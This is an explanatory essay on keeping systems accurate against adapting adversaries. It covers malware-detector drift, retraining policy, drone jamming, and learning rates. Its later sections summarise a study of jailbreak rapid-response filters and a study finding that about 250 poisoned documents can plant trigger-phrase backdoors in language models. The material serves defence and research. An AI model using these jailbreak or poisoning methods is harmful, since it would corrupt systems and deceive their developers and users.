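Malware detection provides better evidence of how quickly a detector goes out of date, because researchers can collect dated samples of malicious programs. *LAMDA* (2025) is a collection of Android apps built for this purpose. Detectors did well on apps from the same period as their training data, but their performance fell sharply as the time gap grew. They missed more and more malware, while their false alarm rate stayed low, probably because harmless apps change less.

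*AndroTruth* (2025) tests a related task, assigning each malicious app to its family. One classifier trained on apps from before 2020 identified the families of later apps correctly only 11.5 per cent of the time. When the cutoff was 2022, it was right 29.9 per cent of the time. Both results are far below those from a random split of the same data. A few large families probably account for most of the errors, because a score that weights every family equally was higher, at 43 and 62 per cent. The later cutoff also provides more training data, so the improvement doesn't mean that malware was changing more slowly.

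Average accuracy can hide a classifier's poor performance on one malware family. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reports on classifiers that researchers periodically retrained using two-month windows. Accuracy settled at about 98 per cent for four malware families, but for a fifth, wacatac, it dropped to 60 per cent in the middle of the year. If the five families were equally common, average accuracy would still have been about 90 per cent.

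### Tests that mix old and new data

Many published tests hide this decline. If researchers shuffle several years of malware and set aside a random part for testing, the detector trains on some programs newer than those in the test. It may have trained on a close relative of almost every test program, which it could not have done in real use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this *temporal bias*.

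The same review describes *spatial bias*, in which the share of malware in the test is unrealistic. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless programs. If half the test programs are malicious, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 1 per cent of programs are malicious in real use, 48 per cent of its alarms are correct, although its error rates are the same. According to the review, the two biases invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

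*DRMD* (2025) sets out three conditions for a fair test. All the training programs must be older than the test programs, each test must use programs from a single period, and the share of malware must match its share in the real world. It then averages the detector's scores, P_1 to P_N, over N successive periods, with the first and last counted at half weight:

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_N}{N-1}$$

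A detector that scores 95, 85, 65 and 45 per cent in four successive periods has an average of (47.5 + 85 + 65 + 22.5)/3, or about 73 per cent, with the first and last scores given half weight. This average is a fairer summary than the first score, but anyone deciding when to retrain also needs to know the last score, 45 per cent.

Even a test that follows these rules uses malware written before the detector existed. The attackers who wrote it were trying to evade other detectors, so the test measures how well the detector handles changes that weren't made to evade it. Once many people use the detector, attackers have a reason to find its weaknesses, and its accuracy could fall faster.

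### When to retrain

*When to Retrain* gives the example of a fraud model whose error rate climbs 5 per cent in an afternoon. The team can retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence, or wait for next week's scheduled update. Companies commonly retrain at fixed intervals, partly because they have little evidence about when another policy would be better.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple, but it delays the response to a change. With weekly retraining, the delay averages three and a half days if changes come at random times. The team also retrains when nothing has changed. Retraining only after detecting a change could avoid both problems. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that this worked about as well as scheduled retraining, and that both were better on average than not retraining the classifier.

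How quickly a deployed detector is updated depends on finding a signal that reliably predicts when its accuracy will fall. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families*, measures of how much a classifier's rules had changed correlated only weakly with the next change in accuracy. The correlations averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. They were even weaker with two-week windows than with two-month ones, which suggests that these malware families changed gradually.

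Retraining less before a change doesn't guarantee better results. On all five data streams with a known change time, the three-response system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* retrained fewer times before the change than a simpler system did, but it matched or beat the simpler system's overall score on only one. Some of the early retraining may have been useful, because the streams already contained some natural drift.

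Testing a new version also takes time, but skipping the tests is risky because an update can block honest customers or miss fraud that the old version caught. Before switching, large payment companies often use *shadow deployment*, in which the new version runs alongside the current one without making decisions, to see how it would have handled real payments. Late labels prolong this test because the company can't fully compare the two versions until it knows which payments were fraudulent.

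### A filter that learns from one example

Language-model developers face the same problem with *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to give harmful information it has learned to withhold. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers accept that some attacks will succeed and focus on blocking each new type after seeing very few examples. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, tested how much a developer could learn from a single successful attack of each type.

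In one experiment, an input filter protected three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). The filter was a smaller language model that read each request and decided whether to block it. The experiment used six published types of attack. Some disguised the request, some built up to it over a conversation, and others used a second language model to keep rewording it.

The defence works in three steps. First, the developer finds one successful attack of each type. Second, another language model summarises how the attack works and writes up to 1,000 variants that use the same approach to ask for different harmful things. The paper calls this step *proliferation*. Third, the developer retrains the filter on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks and an equal number of harmless requests. The developer also adjusts how readily the filter blocks requests, so that the system refuses as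 many requests in the training data as before.

Peng and colleagues tested the retrained filter on new attacks of the same six types, none of which asked for the same harmful things as the training examples. Averaged over the three models, the success rate fell by 99.6 per cent, a factor of more than 240. The team also tested modified versions of each type, to imitate attackers who alter an old method. The success rate of these fell by 93.6 per cent, a factor of more than 15.

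Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the filter only on many copies of the original examples, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded across both tests. With 1,000 variants per type, this fell to 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently. The variants were useful even though some no longer contained a harmful request.

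The team compared four other ways of using the same examples:

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Changes the filter's weights | Best on both tests |
| Text patterns | Blocks requests that match patterns written by a language model | More than 15-fold reduction on the same attacks, much weaker on modified ones |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Also much weaker on modified attacks |
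| Examples in context | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on modified attacks than the two methods above |
| Added reminder | Appends a short text to the user's request | Gained little from more variants |

Developers could adapt the filter in context, by adding examples to its prompt, without waiting for a retrained version. Retraining gave better protection, but developers could use the examples until the retrained version is ready.

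All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system. The retrained filter had the smallest increase, but this result makes the filter look better than it is, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection. Peng and colleagues think the filter partly adapted to that collection.

### What a rapid response still needs

The study measures how many examples an update needs, not how long it takes. It assumes the developer can recognise a successful attack after the model has answered, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. In the experiment, an automatic classifier labelled which attacks had succeeded, and the defender received the examples without having to search for them.

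Finding an example of a new attack quickly could matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day and half of them succeed. If the developer takes five days to find an example and update the filter, 250 attempts succeed before the fix. If the update then reduces successes 240-fold, about one attempt succeeds every five days. Finding the example and updating the filter in one day would prevent 200 successes, while doubling the reduction to 480-fold would prevent about one every ten days.

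Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report attacks, monitoring use of the model, and setting up procedures and automated systems for responding quickly. They add that a rapid response is suitable only if each failure does limited harm. It would be inadequate if a single answer could enable a disaster, because the defence starts only after the first attack succeeds.

The modified attacks were also ready-made, and nobody redesigned them after seeing how the retrained filter behaved. Peng and colleagues note that defences against fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt, sometimes within hours of release. KataGo's repairs also failed against newly trained opponents. The 15-fold reduction is therefore better evidence about attackers who make small changes than about those who study the new filter. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current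 systems, but a developer today could also use a better model to write the variants.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Physical systems need new parts as well as new data. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that drones use for control and navigation, and both keep changing their drones to get round the jamming.

Estimates of how long an advantage lasts range from a day to several months. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. It gives no source for these figures, which cover all kinds of technology. Ukrainian and NATO experts quoted by Breaking Defense said drones and defences against them needed upgrading about every eight weeks.

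*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, provides more direct evidence, drawing on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials, engineers and other specialists. It reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between. Small drones change faster, and a single technique can fail even sooner. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer told the Kyiv Independent that the jamming his unit uses to bring down a type of drone sometimes stops working overnight.

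If a countermeasure lasts five weeks and the reply takes five weeks to develop, the replying side is always behind, according to the earlier calculation. Developing several replies at once doesn't make any of them faster to develop, but one can be ready before the enemy's next change. Sharing small improvements between units also helps.

How long a countermeasure lasts depends partly on whether it removes a weakness or just moves it. In 2023, small drones mainly used two radio bands. Over the next two years they spread across a much wider range of frequencies, and defenders responded with more jammers. Drones controlled through a thin optical fibre have no radio link to jam. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use of them to March 2024 and says that Ukraine copied it within a week. More than two years later, soldiers still can't jam these drones and rely on nets, shotguns and other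 physical defences. However, the spool of fibre is heavy, and the fibre can catch on trees.

Copying an idea is also much quicker than mass-producing the equipment. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-controlled drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, but that fibre production grew only in 2024 and 2025. The officer interviewed by the Kyiv Independent needed about 150 pieces of equipment that depended on American chips, and waited ten or eleven months for 12 of them.

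People do most of the adapting. Soldiers in one unit have to identify unfamiliar signals, try out countermeasures and tell other units what works. Some drones change frequency automatically when they detect jamming, but they can do this by following programmed rules, without learning. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that the learned functions in drones could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human judgement and further training. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with these functions on a large scale at the time.

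Learned functions can still make jamming less effective. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A drone that can finish its flight without a radio link doesn't have to learn to avoid each new jammer. Ukrainian developers also train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly when conditions change. Ukraine's military began buying 10,000 drones with learned functions in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones in total.

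These functions have since become more common. By December 2026, some Russian long-range drones could navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and some could follow a target after a pilot had selected it. But according to the Kyiv Independent, engineers still respond to new jamming by changing a drone's programming or hardware between flights.

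## When the adversary supplies the training data

Updating a system more often helps against an opponent who changes tactics, but it also gives the newest data more influence, and some of that data may come from the opponent. *Poisoning* means influencing a system by supplying some of its training data. A system that can learn from only a few examples may also need only a few poisoned ones to learn something false.

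### One setting for speed and vulnerability

Suppose a shop keeps a running estimate of its typical order value and flags orders far above it. If x_t is the current estimate and o_t the latest order, the shop moves the estimate part of the way towards the order:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + r\,(o_t - x_t)$$

The fraction r is the *learning rate*. If orders settle at a new level, the share of the gap remaining after n orders is (1 − r)^n. With r = 0.1, that share falls below 10 per cent after 22 orders, and with r = 0.01, after 230.

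| Learning rate | Observations needed to cover 90% of a real change | Share of the gap covered by one false observation | By ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 10% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 230 | 1% | 10% |

If the typical order rises from £50 to £150, an estimate with a rate of 0.1 reaches £140 after 22 orders, while one with a rate of 0.01 reaches only £70. But a single false order of £1,050 immediately moves the faster estimate from £50 to £150, and the slower one only to £60. The formula applies the same r to true and false orders, so raising r to adapt faster also makes the estimate easier to distort with false orders.

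A low learning rate protects against a short burst of false data but not against a steady supply. If 1 per cent of orders are false and each is £1,000 above the honest average, the estimate ends up about £10 too high on average, whatever the learning rate. Slower learning only delays the error and makes it fluctuate less.

Without an adversary, the best rate depends on how much of the variation in the data is real change and how much is noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, point out that much earlier research considered only one of the two. Suppose the true value takes a random step with variance v between observations, and each observation has noise with variance s. The best constant rate then satisfies

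$$\frac{r^2}{1-r} = \frac{v}{s}$$

A learning rate of 0.1 is right if the noise is typically about 9.5 times as large as the steps, and a rate of 0.01 is right if it is about 100 times as large. An adversary who supplies false observations that look like real change leads the learner to choose a higher rate than it should.

### How people set their learning rate

People often learn faster when conditions are *volatile*, meaning that the underlying values keep changing. Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, moved people at random between two imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines. In the stable casino, one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In the volatile one, the chances were 90 and 10 per cent, but the machines swapped roles every 16 to 24 turns. People's choices implied a higher learning rate in the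 volatile casino, even though the casino could change from one turn to the next. Some of this difference remained in a later test, when both casinos had become equally volatile without warning.

*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. At a rate of 0.75, two observations move an estimate 94 per cent of the way to a new true value, but a single false observation moves it 75 per cent of the way to the false value. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, however, people had a higher learning rate in the stable environment, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

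People adapt to volatility better than to noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) varied both in a game where 70 people chose between two shapes to win money and avoid losses. An ideal learner would learn faster when the values became more volatile and more slowly when the results became noisier. The participants learned faster with more volatility but did not consistently slow down with more noise. When volatility was low, extra noise even made them learn faster. A simulated learner with only a rough estimate of uncertainty behaved similarly because it mistook some of the noise for change. An adversary might therefore make people easier to mislead just by making results noisier, although this experiment did not include an adversary.

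People also adjust their learning rate on two time scales. Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026), in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, ran two experiments, with 50 and 53 people, in which players tried to catch crabs at six places around an island. One sighting predicted where the next crabs would appear better at some places than at others. Players lowered their learning rate during each visit, and over many visits they learned different starting rates for different places. Their rates levelled off at about 0.3, although the best rate would have kept falling towards zero because the crabs' average position did not change during a visit. The players were therefore overreacting to noise, but keeping their learning rate up would have helped them if that average position had changed.

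People can respond appropriately to a surprise if they know what it means. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026) describes a colour-prediction task in which participants were told whether extreme colours would be one-offs or signs of a lasting change. They learned less from the one-offs. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* describes similar behaviour in a game about blocking cannonballs. Players moved their shield far after an extreme shot if such shots meant the cannon had a new aim, but not if they were one-offs. An adversary doesn't explain its surprises, and it gains if the learner mistakes a deceptive one-off for a lasting change.

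A program can also learn to steer people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), a study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and elsewhere, used neural networks to design opponents that pushed people's choices towards a chosen pattern. The method worked in three experiments.

### How little false data can be enough

Spammers can poison spam filters because they write some of the messages that the filters learn from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular messages.

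Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, and it was soon posting racist messages after users bombarded it with offensive material. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) describes Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning. By Friday the company's head of research had apologised, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay shows how quickly a system that responds to the public can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about learning than a controlled experiment, because its posts alone don't show how much it had learned and how much it was just repeating.

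*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of poisoning in language-model pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They tried to give each model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The behaviour in this study was producing gibberish.

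The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and only about one in 620,000 of its training tokens came from the poisoned documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1 per cent, a figure from one of those studies, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length to poison the largest model.

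Clean text probably gave so little protection because hardly any of it contained the trigger. An honest order pulls the running estimate back after a false one, but a clean document that never mentions the trigger does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models may be easier to poison because they need fewer examples to learn.

The same pattern held for two other behaviours. One was switching from English to German, tested by continuing the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. The other was complying with harmful requests, tested only in *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

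The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the training that developers normally do afterwards. It also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations. In its account of the work, Anthropic says earlier research found it harder to bypass safeguards or make a model write insecure code than to make it produce gibberish. The largest model was also small by current standards, and its 260 billion training tokens were less than 1 per cent of Llama 4 Scout's total. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but how much depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

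Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the false data first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them. But if a system learns from each message as it arrives, the developer has no time to inspect the data first.

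### What protection costs in speed

One protection is to limit how much any one source can contribute. Suppose a shop retrains its fraud filter on 1,000 reports a day, 300 of them from a single source and no more than a few from any other. A daily limit of 10 reports per source cuts the largest source's share from 30 to 1.4 per cent. But an honest investigator with 40 examples of a new fraud would need four days to submit them all, and an attacker with 30 accounts could still submit 300 reports a day. The shop could ignore reports from new accounts for a month, but this would also delay reports from honest new customers.

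*Robust averages* reduce the influence of extreme observations. The shop that tracks order values could treat any order more than £100 from its estimate as if it were exactly £100 away. With a rate of 0.1, the false order of £1,050 then raises the estimate by £10 instead of £100, so the attacker needs ten such orders to raise it by £100. The estimate still covers 90 per cent of a genuine rise from £50 to £150 in 22 orders, but if typical orders rose to £1,050, it would need 90 orders instead of 22 to cover the same share of the change.

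Another robust average is the median, the middle value of the sorted observations. If the shop takes the median of the last nine orders, four false ones can't push it outside the range of the honest ones. For the same reason, it takes five honest orders at a new level to move the median there. The median is no use for detecting rare events. If a new fraud makes up 1 per cent of payments, a method that ignores the most unusual few per cent may miss the fraud for as long as it lasts.

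Testing before release can catch false data that make a system worse at its ordinary work. The defender can train one version with a suspicious batch and one without, then reject the batch if it lowers accuracy on cases that investigators have checked. Checking 20 sources separately takes 20 extra training runs, which is practical for a small filter but not for a large language model. Each test also keeps the old version in use longer.

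Backdoors are harder to find this way because the system behaves normally until it meets the trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned in fine-tuning did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tests without finding anything wrong. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training, and developing methods to search the finished model for hidden behaviour.

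Saving earlier versions of a filter takes a shop almost no time, but reverting to one can take time and undo useful learning. Suppose false data arrive on day 10 and the shop discovers them on day 20. Going back to the day 9 version removes their effect, along with everything the filter learned from honest data since then. If one of those updates had blocked a new fraud, thieves can use that fraud again. The shop can recover the honest updates only if it recorded where each example came from and retrains without the false ones. The shop also has to work out when the poisoning began, and gradual poisoning may have no obvious starting point.

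A system can respond quickly and still limit the damage from false data by making fast changes temporary. For example, an investigator's new rule could take effect immediately and expire after a week unless slower checks confirm it. If the rule is based on false reports, it would then block honest customers for a week rather than indefinitely.

### False information in context

The difference between adapting in context and updating weights may have a parallel in the brain. According to the crab-fishing study by Simoens and colleagues, fast learning in the brain may depend on patterns of activity, and slow learning on changes in the connections between neurons. They cite an experiment in which blocking these changes in one brain region stopped mice from improving across sessions, though trained mice could still learn within a session.

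When a model adapts in context, there is no retrained version to test before use. The model may act on a false statement as soon as it reads it. The rock-paper-scissors player who faked a habit exploited the same kind of immediate learning.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026) finds that cues as small as a default, a recommendation or a highlighted option can dominate a language model's choices. Showing the models examples of how to decide made some of them less erratic but did little to reduce their sensitivity to these cues. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (2026) examines a model that takes advice from other models, one of which gives misleading suggestions. Some of the errors are obvious, such as a formula for the wrong shape of beam, while others change a single value that only a specialist would question. Some of the bad advice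 cites invented standards or articles, so anyone checking it has to confirm that the references exist and support the advice.

Limits on each source carry over only partly to text in a model's context. Software can restrict how much text comes from one website or adviser, but one false sentence may be enough to change the answer. Labelling a source as unreliable may not help much either. The models Kwon and colleagues tested kept copying bad programs even when given the programs' low rewards.

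Software can apply a form of robust averaging by giving the model each source separately and taking a majority vote of its answers. With five sources, an attacker would have to corrupt three to be sure of controlling the result. However, the model has to answer five times, and it can't solve problems that require combining facts from different sources. The vote will also reject the correct answer if only one source covers a new tactic.

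Developers can test in advance how a model reacts to misleading text, but they can't test every context it will be given. The nearest equivalent for untested contexts is a check before each important action. A shop could let a model flag a payment immediately but require a second source or a person to confirm any change to a customer's account. Only decisions that could do serious harm would be delayed.

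False data is easier to reverse when it is in the model's context than when it has changed the weights, because removing the text restores the model's earlier behaviour. But the software also has to delete any summaries or saved notes based on that text, or the error will return in later sessions. Deleting text can't undo what the model has already done, such as approving a payment for goods that have since shipped.
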